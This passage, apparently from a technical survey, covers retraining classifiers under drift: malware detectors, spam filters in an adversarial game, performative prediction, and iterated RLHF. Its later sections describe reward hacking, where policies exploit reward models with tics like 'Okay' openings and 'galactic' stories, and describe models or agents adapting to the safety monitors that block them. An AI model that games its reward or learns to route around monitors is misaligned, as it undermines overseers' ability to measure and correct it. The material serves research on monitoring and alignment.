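| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling about 30 apps a month gave Drebin more than half of the possible gain, and labelling 150 gave it 85%. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, labelling 150 apps takes about two days, while labelling all of a month's apps would take more than a month. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) combines selective labelling with *pseudo-labels*, which the classifier itself assigns to unlabelled apps. The combination performed about as well as full retraining but needed up to 90% less labelling.

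Two alternatives needed no new training labels but had other drawbacks. Setting aside low-confidence cases for a person to inspect raised Drebin's average F1 to 0.72, about as much as the 709 labels did, but 10,283 apps had to be inspected. Raising the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data from 10% to 50% increased its F1 from 0.32 to 0.53, but false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160.

Labelling the cases a classifier is uncertain about is an efficient way to retrain it, but it can't replace random audits, because those cases will rarely include a new kind of malware that the classifier confidently marks as safe.

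### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, compared three policies: never retraining, retraining at every interval, and retraining only after a drift alarm. They took 23,380 samples from five Android malware families, sorted each family by date, and split it into batches of 50. Half of each batch was available for training and half for testing. The classifiers had to tell one family from another, not malware from harmless apps. The alarm grouped similar samples into clusters and went off when the quality of the clustering changed by more than a set amount.

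Never retraining was by far the worst policy. Retraining after alarms came within 1% of the accuracy of retraining at every interval, and it took 256 training runs instead of 423. The reduction in training runs ranged from 31% for the family that triggered alarms most often to 49% for the one that triggered them least.

These results are weaker evidence for alarms than they seem, because the alarm went off for more than half of the batches and Mishra and Stamp didn't test a schedule with the same number of training runs. Retraining on roughly three of every five batches, chosen without an alarm, might have worked just as well.

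Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, made the fairer comparison by giving every policy the same budget. The study, published in August 2026, used three sources of data: artificial streams of 10,000 cases, records of network traffic that included intrusions, and loans that borrowers either repaid or defaulted on. On the artificial streams, the correct labels changed halfway through. The change was either abrupt, gradual over 1,000 cases, or recurring, with the old and new rules alternating every 1,000 cases. A policy could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times in all, and each new classifier came into use only after a delay of 11, 105 or 520 cases. These are the average accuracies after the change on the artificial streams, for classifiers that stayed fixed between retrainings:

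| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain after an ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule clearly worked better than retraining on alarms when the change was abrupt or gradual. Alarms did slightly better with recurring changes, because they tended to go off soon after each switch, but that difference could be due to chance. On the network data, accuracy after an abrupt change was 88% with the schedule, 78% with the error threshold and 62% with ADWIN, though Dasari had only three versions of each real stream.

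The error threshold went off too easily. With the shortest delay, it used up its whole budget before the change. It was set to go off when more than 27% of the last 200 decisions were wrong, and the normal error rate was 23.8%. The standard error of a rate measured on 200 cases is about 3 percentage points, so chance alone would push the measured rate past the threshold about one time in eight. ADWIN went off too rarely and used only 30% of its budget when the change was gradual. Better settings would help both alarms, but Dasari had already tuned them on abrupt changes, and settings that gave few false alarms on one stream gave many on another.

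Delay also affected the number of retrainings, because no policy could start one while another was under way. With a delay of 520 cases and a retraining scheduled every 500, every second retraining was skipped, so the schedule used only half its budget, without any warning. After an abrupt change, the same rule raised the error-threshold policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%, because it stopped the policy from wasting its budget so quickly.

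Classifiers that learned from every case as it arrived reached about 77% on the artificial streams under every retraining policy, including never retraining. But they needed a correct label for each case immediately, which safety monitors rarely get.

### The best interval for a schedule

A simple model gives a starting point for choosing the interval between refits. Suppose a refit costs *c* and fully restores the monitor, after which the daily loss from its errors grows by *a* each day.

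1. After *t* days, the loss is *at* per day.
2. Over an interval of *T* days, these losses add up to *aT*²/2.
3. Adding the cost of one refit and dividing by *T* gives the average daily cost, *c*/*T* + *aT*/2.
4. This is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *a*/2, is zero:

*T* = √(2*c*/*a*)

If a refit takes 40 hours of staff time and the daily loss grows by the equivalent of 0.2 hours each day, the best interval is √(80/0.2) = 20 days. Refitting then takes an average of 2 hours a day, and errors add the equivalent of 2 more. Refitting every 10 days or every 40 would raise the total from 4 hours a day to 5, so even an interval that is wrong by a factor of two adds only 25%. This tolerance is useful because *a* is hard to estimate. The operator has to measure how fast errors increase and decide how many hours of staff time a missed harmful case is equivalent to.

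If the newest training data is already *L* days old when the refitted monitor comes into use, the loss starts at *aL* instead of zero. This raises the average loss by *aL* whatever the retraining interval, so the best interval stays the same. Card companies can wait 30 days or more for a fraud label. With *a* = 0.2, a 30-day wait adds 6 hours a day, more than refitting and errors combined in the example, so getting labels sooner would save more than any adjustment to the schedule.

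### When a new model changes everything at once

The formula assumes that losses grow steadily. That is only roughly true of malware, and it is wrong for a monitor whose errors jump when the developer releases a new version of the monitored model.

Suppose a release comes every 60 days and adds 10 hours to the daily loss until someone refits the monitor, and nothing changes between releases. An operator who averages the jumps over time will estimate *a* as 10/60 = 0.167, and the formula will give a refit interval of about 22 days. On average, each release then comes 11 days before the next refit and leads to 110 hours of loss. Including the refits, the total is 3.7 hours a day. Refitting once for each release, before the new version goes into use, takes 40/60 = 0.67 hours a day. The total is more than five times as high on the 22-day schedule because most of its refits come when nothing has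 changed since the last one, and the rest come late.

It is better to revalidate the monitor before each release, and also on a schedule to catch changes in traffic. The operator runs the stored test cases through the new version, resets the threshold, and refits the monitor if recall is still too low. A check usually takes much less time than a refit. In Duan's benchmark, about 2% of frozen probes had a big drop in AUROC after quantisation and 45% after fine-tuning. If a check takes 4 hours and a refit takes 40, an operator who refits only after a big drop would spend an average of about 5 hours per quantisation and 22 per fine-tune.

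The schedule then handles gradual changes in what users send, and the operator can set its interval with the formula, using errors measured between releases. Refitting a probe on old prompts after a release corrects errors caused by the new activations, but it doesn't train the probe on new kinds of request. The scheduled refit should therefore go ahead unless the refit for the release included newly labelled traffic.

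Alarms are still useful for unannounced changes, such as a sudden wave of misuse or an update by an outside supplier. Dasari suggests retraining on a schedule, with extra retraining after alarms, but has not tested this. The experiments suggest reserving part of the retraining budget for the schedule, so that false alarms can't use it all.

### How much new data to wait for

An operator who retrains a monitor too soon after traffic changes has few new examples to train it on, but waiting keeps a stale monitor in use. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose a test called CALIPER that estimates when enough data has arrived to retrain. It needs no labels or trial retraining, and it works on time series, such as car sensor readings.

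1. After a drift alarm, collect new readings. Each time one arrives, predict it from what followed similar readings since the alarm.
2. Weight each earlier reading by exp(−θ*r*), where *r* is its distance from the current one. A larger θ concentrates the prediction on the closest matches.
3. Repeat the prediction with several values of θ and add up the errors for each.
4. Retrain once the total error never rises as θ increases, provided that the close matches are numerous enough.

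The idea behind step 4 is that close matches give better predictions only if the data already shows a consistent pattern. To count the matches, CALIPER uses the *effective sample size*, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* are the weights. If 10 of 100 readings have weight 1 and the other 90 have weight 0.1, the effective size is 19²/10.9, or about 33. The effective size must be at least a constant times *d* + 1, where *d* is the number of values in each reading.

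Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with always waiting for 128, 512 or 2,048 readings. The best fixed number varied widely. For one type of neural network, 512 was the best on data from a simulated chemical plant and the worst on recordings of human movement. CALIPER usually matched or came close to the best result.

The method won't transfer directly to most safety monitors, because one user's prompt is little help in predicting the next user's. Activations also contain many numbers. McKenzie and colleagues' probes use 8,192 per token, so the test would need an effective sample of more than 8,000 even if the constant were 1. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest compressing such data first. A more practical check is to refit the monitor once on half of the newly labelled cases and once on all of them, then compare the two versions on cases that neither has used. If the second is hardly better,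 waiting for more data will probably help little.

### Whether to discard the old data

An operator can postpone the decision by running the old and new classifiers side by side. Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues (2020), in *DriftSurf*, describe a method that does this:

1. If the classifier's error on the latest batch is well above its best so far, start training a second classifier on new data only, and keep updating the first.
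2. For a fixed number of batches, make predictions with whichever of the two did better on the previous batch.
3. At the end, keep whichever did better over the whole period.

A false alarm then does little harm, because the old classifier and its data are still available. Tahmasbi and colleagues compared DriftSurf with a method that discards the old classifier at every alarm. DriftSurf had a lower error rate on seven of 13 streams, the same rate on three and a higher one on three. On forest cover data, where the other method kept raising alarms, DriftSurf's error rate was 26.8% and the other method's was 31.3%.

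DriftSurf did better on seven of the 13 streams than an idealised method that is given the true date of each change and retrains from scratch at that point. Knowing when a change happened is therefore not enough to justify discarding the earlier data. On a stream of electricity prices, the best method was one that never discarded any data.

Old data helps because a classifier trained on few cases is inaccurate even if all of them are current. Tahmasbi and colleagues assume that the error from training on only *n* cases is at most *hn*^(−α), with α between ½ and 1. With *h* = 1 and α = ½, this limit is 0.05 for 400 new cases and 0.01 for 10,000 old and new cases together. The old cases are then worth keeping if their outdated patterns add less than 0.04 to the error. Once 2,500 new cases have arrived, the limit for the new data alone is 0.02, and the old cases are worth keeping only if they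 add less than about 0.01.

Running two safety monitors side by side takes little compute if they are probes, but choosing between them requires labelled harmful cases. Until there are enough labels, the operator could flag whatever either monitor flags. If each has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is at most 2%.

What to keep also depends on what has changed:

- After an update to the monitored model, the operator should keep a probe's old prompts and labels but replace the stored activations.
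- If users send new kinds of request, the old examples are still correctly labelled. They are worth keeping, with enough new examples beside them to have some influence.
- If the content policy changes, or the monitored model gains a dangerous skill, the operator should relabel the affected cases, since keeping them as they are would teach the monitor the old rule.

Old attacks can also come back. Mishra and Stamp found that classifiers they never retrained sometimes became more accurate again, probably because malware authors had reused old variants. An operator who trains only on recent cases should therefore still keep old harmful cases for testing.

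## Spam filtering, where the senders adapt to the filter

The malware studies replay a fixed record of apps, so the choice of detector doesn't affect the apps. When a deployed spam filter blocks a message, however, the sender has a reason to write a different one. Drift is *responsive* if it happens because of the classifier and *indifferent* if it would have happened anyway, as when a developer compresses a monitored model to save money.

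Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call responsive drift "performative" and indifferent drift "intrinsic", and point out that ordinary drift detectors can't tell them apart. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) notes that the usual definition of concept drift doesn't separate them either. The difference matters for retraining because a refit after responsive drift can itself cause the next change, while a refit after indifferent drift works until something else changes.

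### How spam changes

*"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) gave early evidence that spam's share of email and its wording both change over time. When Fawcett combined one archive's spam from 2002 with his own saved mail, the weekly spam share ranged from 67% to 99%. In another user's inbox, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. The words "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged in one week of 2002 with a wave of bank-transfer scams, whereas "free" and "click" recurred throughout the year.

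Changes of topic like these are mostly not responses to the filter. Fawcett treats as a separate cause of drift the "arms race" in which senders disguised their wording as filters learned to check subject lines and then message bodies. Fawcett didn't measure how much of the drift came from each cause.

*A review of spam email detection* (Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) has the same difficulty, because its collections of mail differ in source as well as age. A filter trained on mail from a linguistics mailing list in 2000 had an error rate of 0.86% on held-out mail from the same collection and 18% to 25% on four collections from 2002 to 2010. The paper's most quoted figure, an error rate of 48.81%, comes from a filter trained on 2010 mail and tested on the linguistics list. That filter had an error rate of only 6% on mail from 2002 to 2006 that came from public forums,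 as its training mail did. The source of the mail may therefore matter as much as its age.

Large mail providers describe retraining as continuous. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* credits machine learning "powered by user feedback" with helping Gmail keep up with new tactics. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that a new language model blocks 20% more spam and reviews 1,000 times more user reports a day than before. Wen also expected a second wave of attacks that season as senders adjusted. Since April 2025, Microsoft has used a phishing model that "progressively learns" from real attempts. A later Microsoft announcement describes an AI system that grades the messages users report and feeds the results back into the company's defences. Gmail blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to Ramírez (2026) in *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos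 de phishing diarios*, and Google finds that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. None of these accounts gives a retraining interval, or error rates before and after retraining.

### A game between the sender and the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) argued that methods for concept drift don't solve this problem, because they account for data that changes over time but not for data that changes in response to the classifier. It modelled filtering as a game instead.

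1. The operator trains an ordinary filter on unaltered mail.
2. For each blocked message, the sender finds the cheapest alteration that would get it through, and makes it if it costs less than the message would earn.
3. The operator works out which alterations the sender will make and adjusts the filter for them.

Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature *xᵢ* as if the features were independent:

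log-odds of spam = log(prior odds) + Σ log(P(*xᵢ* | spam) / P(*xᵢ* | legitimate))

A filter with two features illustrates the contest between spammers and the filter. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, "free" appears in 800 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, while "meeting" appears in 50 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones.

| Words in the message | Legitimate | Spam before the sender adapts | Spam afterwards |
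|---|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 50 | 760 | 0 |
| Both | 50 | 40 | 800 |
| "meeting" only | 450 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 450 | 190 | 190 |

As in one of Dalvi and colleagues' settings, the operator gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each missed spam and loses 10 for each legitimate message blocked. Blocking a group of messages scores better than passing it only if the group contains more than 5.5 spam messages for each legitimate one. The group with only "free" has about 15, so the filter blocks it and passes everything else, catching 760 spam messages and wrongly blocking 50 legitimate ones.

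Suppose a message that gets through is worth 20 to the sender. Adding "meeting" reduces that value by 1, and removing "free" reduces it by 25 because it spoils the sales pitch. The sender adds "meeting" to all 760 blocked messages, and the filter now catches nothing.

To adjust the filter, the operator recalculates how common each kind of message *x′* will be among altered spam:

P_altered(*x′* | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over every message *x* that ends up as *x′*

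Messages with both words now make up 80% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 16. The adjusted filter blocks these messages and passes those with only "free". It catches 800 spam messages, 40 more than the original filter did, and still blocks 50 legitimate ones.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this approach on the same linguistics-list collection, which has 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 unaltered spam messages.

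| What the sender can do | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adjusted filter blocked at most one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter, so the gains didn't come from blocking more legitimate mail. But these figures are a best case, because the adjusted filter was tested against exactly the sender it was designed for.

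### Unknown costs and repeated rounds

The game assumes that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the sender knows the filter's probabilities. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, and Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. The sender's costs also change. Google has sued a group it accuses of using Google's Gemini model to help build spam messages (Claims Journal, *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says*, 2026), and such tools presumably reduce the work of rewriting messages.

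A wrong guess about the sender's costs can make the adjusted filter catch much less spam than the original. If adding "meeting" really cost 21, the sender would not change the messages. The adjusted filter, which passes messages with only "free", would then catch 40 of the 1,000 spam messages, while the original would have caught 760.

Once the sender notices the adjusted filter, it has reason to stop adding "meeting". If the operator then retrains on the new mail, the result is the original filter, and the cycle starts again. Dalvi and colleagues saw this when they simulated repeated rounds. Once spam contained an innocent word, the filter stopped treating that word as a sign of legitimate mail, so the sender dropped it, and it became useful again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, but in every round it performed better than a filter not adjusted for the sender.

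Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Adversarial classification* (2018) replaces the game with a risk analysis, in which the operator assigns probabilities to what the opponent might do. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the learner observes only people's altered features, without access to the original ones or to people's costs of altering them. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions whether people respond as rationally as these models assume.

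### Choosing a filter with the response in mind

An operator can also choose the filter that will work best after senders have responded to it, which is the aim of *strategic classification*. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) describes this as a repeated game in which the learner announces a classifier and each person then changes their features in whatever way benefits them most. One of the first versions, by Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer in 2011, was about spam, according to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020).

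In the two-word example, the best choice is to block every message that contains "free". Adding "meeting" no longer helps the sender, and removing "free" isn't worthwhile. The filter catches 800 spam messages and blocks 100 legitimate ones, for a total value of 500 to the operator. The original filter is worth −550 once the sender adapts to it, which is worse than having no filter, worth 0.

Retraining on recent mail will undo this choice. While the filter blocks every "free" message, the sender has no reason to add "meeting", so the group with both words contains only 40 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. A filter fitted to that mail would let the group through, and the sender would start adding "meeting" again. An operator should therefore be slow to relax a rule just because recent traffic shows little of the abuse it blocks, since the rule may be deterring that abuse.

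Adjusting the threshold to account for adaptation also affects people who don't adapt. In the first worked example, recall fell from 75% to 37% when people with harmful requests learned to lower their scores by 1. Lowering the threshold by 1 restores recall to 75%, but harmless users haven't changed their scores, so their false positive rate rises from 1% to 9.2%.

### When retraining settles down

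*Performative prediction* is a more general theory of classifiers that change their own data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The theory doesn't depend on why the data changes, so strategic classification is a special case. Another is traffic forecasting, where drivers may take a road because it was forecast to be empty, an example Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) discuss in their review *Performative Prediction*.

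Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges under conditions on three quantities.

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data moves: changing θ by one unit shifts the distribution by at most ε. They measure the shift by the average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
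- The *strong convexity* γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward as θ moves away from its best value. A larger γ ties the best fit more firmly to one place.
- The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when θ or a case moves by one unit.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single *stable point*, a model that doesn't change when retrained on its own data.

1. If two models differ by a distance *r*, the data they produce differs by at most ε*r*.
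2. This changes the average slope of the loss by at most βε*r*.
3. Since the loss curves by at least γ, the best refits to the two sets of data are at most (εβ/γ)*r* apart.

When εβ/γ is below 1, each round therefore brings any two starting points closer together and multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

In the simplest case, θ is a single number that estimates the mean of the data, and the true mean is 1 + *s*θ. With the loss ½(*y* − θ)², γ and β are both 1 and ε is |*s*|, so the theorem guarantees convergence when *s* is between −1 and 1. Each retraining sets the estimate to the current mean, θₜ₊₁ = 1 + *s*θₜ.

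| Round | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1.2 | *s* = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 | 1.59 |

With *s* = 0.5, the estimate settles at 2, where the mean is also 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With *s* = 1.2, the estimate and the mean would be equal at −5, but each round multiplies the estimate's distance from −5 by 1.2, so the estimate diverges. A negative *s* is closer to the spam problem because the data moves away from the estimate. With *s* = −1.2, the estimate swings back and forth in larger steps each round.

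The theorem doesn't cover the two-word filter. A small change in how often the filter blocks a group can make every sender switch at once, so no finite ε describes their response. Retraining may still converge, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the case with *s* = −1.2, fitting each estimate to equal parts of the last two rounds of data gives 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66 and 0.51, and the estimates settle at 0.45. With *s* = 1.2, they still diverge.

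Another remedy is to mix several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that a stable mixture exists, and describes earlier work by Farina and Perdomo that finds one however strongly the data responds to the model. Randomness can also stop the cycle in the two-word example, if the sender knows the odds but not what will happen to a particular message. Suppose the filter always blocks messages with only "free" and blocks those with both words 95% of the time. Adding "meeting" then gives a 5% chance of earning 20, which exactly covers the cost of 1. If the sender adds it to 235 of the 760 messages, the group with both words contains 275 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones, a ratio of exactly 5.5. Neither side can then gain by changing what it does.

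### A stable model need not be the best one

Stability means only that the current data gives no reason to change the model. Another model might do better on the different data it would produce, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber. In the one-number case with *s* = 0.5, the stable estimate is also the best. The two can differ, as in an example from Perdomo and colleagues where a prediction affects the odds of a coin flip. Similarly, a forecast that a borrower will default leads a bank to charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

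Suppose the bank forecasts that a risky applicant will default with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. For safe applicants, the forecast is 0.5 − θ and the true probability is 0.3 − 0.2θ.

| | θ | Forecast for risky applicants | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is perfectly calibrated. The "best" one exaggerates, but it has a lower error because it pushes applicants towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. Steering is a poor goal for a bank, but a safety monitor should steer people away from misuse. An operator should therefore judge a monitor by how much harm still gets through, as well as by how well it fits the data that result from its use.

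Perdomo and colleagues also proved that if the loss changes by at most *L* when a case moves by one unit, every stable point lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal point. So when the data responds only weakly to the model, retraining until the model stops changing gives a nearly optimal model.

### Which AI monitors face responsive drift

People who try to misuse a public AI model can adapt as spam senders do, because they can see when the model refuses a request and try again. Mail providers and card companies hear about many of the cases they miss, but AI developers need random audits to find out how users have adapted.

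A monitored model doesn't normally receive the score of the probe that reads its activations, whereas a spam sender learns whether a message got through. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' account, responsive drift depends on such feedback reaching whoever produced the case, so fine-tuning that makes no use of the monitor's results causes only indifferent drift.

The model adapts to the monitor only if training or deployment gives it feedback from the monitor. The clearest cases are using a reward model's score in reinforcement learning and including a probe's score in the training loss. Developers can also create feedback unintentionally, for example by deleting flagged responses from the training data or releasing the model version that raises the fewest flags. In deployment, an agent may learn that a monitor has blocked an action and try another. A developer should check for all of these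 sources of feedback before relying on a refit.

Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a test for responsive drift that works like a controlled experiment.

1. Divide cases into groups by the value of one feature, and give each group a fixed verdict regardless of what the cases contain.
2. After a set number of cases, swap the verdicts.
3. Check whether cases of each kind become more or less common depending on the verdict they receive.

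On artificial streams of 100,000 cases, longer periods between swaps made responsive drift easier to detect. When there was no responsive drift, the test gave a false alarm in up to 20% of runs.

A developer couldn't safely give arbitrary verdicts on dangerous requests, but it could apply two slightly different thresholds, both acceptable, to randomly chosen groups of users. If the groups' requests began to differ, the monitor would be the likely cause. Users who share what they learn would make the groups' requests more alike, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out responsive drift.

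## Reward models retrained as the trained model changes

Training a language model against a reward model causes responsive drift. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model first learns from people's comparisons of responses by an early version of the language model (the *policy*). As the policy trains for higher rewards, its responses become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data.

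### How the two models train

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

Pr(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(R(*x*, *y*₁) − R(*x*, *y*₂))

Here *x* is the prompt, R is the reward and σ is the logistic function. Training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(R(*x*, *y*_w) − R(*x*, *y*_l))

where *y*_w is the response that people chose and *y*_l the one they rejected. If the chosen response has the higher reward by 2, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it has the lower reward by 2, the loss is 2.13. Adding 5 to every reward for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, since only differences count. A developer who wants to flag low rewards therefore can't assume that one threshold suits all prompts.

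The policy then learns to maximise the average of

R(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

where π is the probability that the current policy gives response *y*, and π₀ is the same probability for the policy before this training. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, measured in nats. For a response of 256 tokens, a divergence of 200 nats means that each token is typically about 2.2 times as likely under the current policy as under the original. The penalty, whose strength is β, keeps the policy close to the kind of response that the reward model can score accurately.

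*Overoptimisation*, a form of reward hacking, occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Suppose quality depends only on length, with a best length of 200 words:

quality = −((length − 200) / 100)²

The early model writes 50 to 150 words, so people prefer the longer response in every pair. A linear reward model therefore scores longer responses higher, and the policy's responses grow from 100 words to 400. The reward keeps rising, but quality rises from −1 to 0 and then falls to −4. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the same pattern in experiments that Leo Gao and colleagues published in 2023, where true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

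### Four rounds of retraining

The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

1. The latest policy, a model with 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better response. It stood in for human judges, so its score counted as the true one.
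3. A new reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, learned from these choices.
4. The policy trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues compared the learned and true scores on 2,000 other instructions.

The experiments used eight random seeds for nearly every configuration and only four for one. The penalty coefficient β was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by just 0.02, and the penalty did little to prevent overoptimisation.

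With the first-round reward model, the true score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between learned and true scores narrowed in each round, but the gains flattened after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Some of the remaining error did not show up in the average scores. In every round, the maximum mean discrepancy between the learned and true scores rose again at high divergence.

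Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds was clearly best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Taking an equal sample from each round, with the total held constant, was slightly better than using only the newest comparisons. By the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as each of the other two, so much of its advantage probably came from its size. A test with 4,000 comparisons from the latest policy alone would have shown whether the older comparisons helped in any way other than making the set larger.

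The length example shows why old comparisons can matter in themselves. Once the policy writes about 400 words, people prefer the shorter response in every new pair. A linear reward model trained only on those pairs would push the policy towards ever shorter responses, much as the retrained spam filter kept returning to its old rule. In the pooled data, longer is better below 150 words and shorter is better above 350, so a flexible enough reward model would give the highest reward to a length somewhere between the two. The real reward models didn't swing this badly, since training on only the newest comparisons still gave much better results than a single round.

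Combining reward models helped less than pooling data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the rounds' reward models, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With 70 million parameters, none of these was much better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score had both come close to pooling data by the fourth round, but training the policy then required running four reward models.

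### Policies that did not recover

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Policies that restarted each time, with the reward model's data sampled in the same way, improved in every round. The reward models were therefore probably good enough, and the lasting damage was in the policy. Wolf and colleagues attribute this damage to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy still sometimes gives.

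Another experiment started each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. Performance improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most didn't recover.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are more pessimistic about retraining. They argue that retraining can reinforce the errors that the policy exploits, because the policy produces the reward model's new training data. In their simulations, the policy first approached the best response and then drifted away from it. This was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. In the length example, a linear reward model trained on the pooled data would receive contradictory evidence and learn almost nothing about length.

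The two studies kept different amounts of old data, which helps reconcile their results. In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the reward model trained on the latest 50 responses, with five new ones each round, so it kept nothing older than ten rounds. The best method in Wolf and colleagues' study kept all its data. Neither study guarantees that retraining will converge, and Wolf and colleagues point out that the convergence theorem for performative prediction doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can change the policy a great deal.

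Gauthier and colleagues propose correcting each response's reward by how much the latest retraining changed it. If retraining has just lowered a response's reward, the reward model had probably overrated it and may still do so. They tested a version of this on a 1-billion-parameter policy, using a judge model to compare its answers with those of a policy trained with ordinary retraining. Of the 817 questions, 374 were ties, and the corrected policy won 54.6% of the rest. A version that used the true preferences won 63.2%, so a better estimate of the reward model's errors would help considerably.

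### Larger models in 2026

Overoptimisation also occurs in much larger policies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward rose throughout, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell.

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
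|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The errors were easy to see across many responses. By the end of training with the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so a monitor that scores one response at a time has no basis for flagging it.

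The second row of the table is for a method that corrects the reward without retraining the reward model. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their rewards and can add to a list one bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model checks all later responses for every habit on the list, and each habit it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. A habit comes off the list once it no longer appears. The benchmark scores still fell slightly from their peak, but by much less.

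Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, but this didn't prevent reward hacking. Overoptimisation likewise remained after Wolf and colleagues' fourth round. Retraining probably removes the errors that a policy has already exploited but leaves others it can still exploit.

More labels on the original model's responses would help only slowly. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward,

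gain ≤ *s*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

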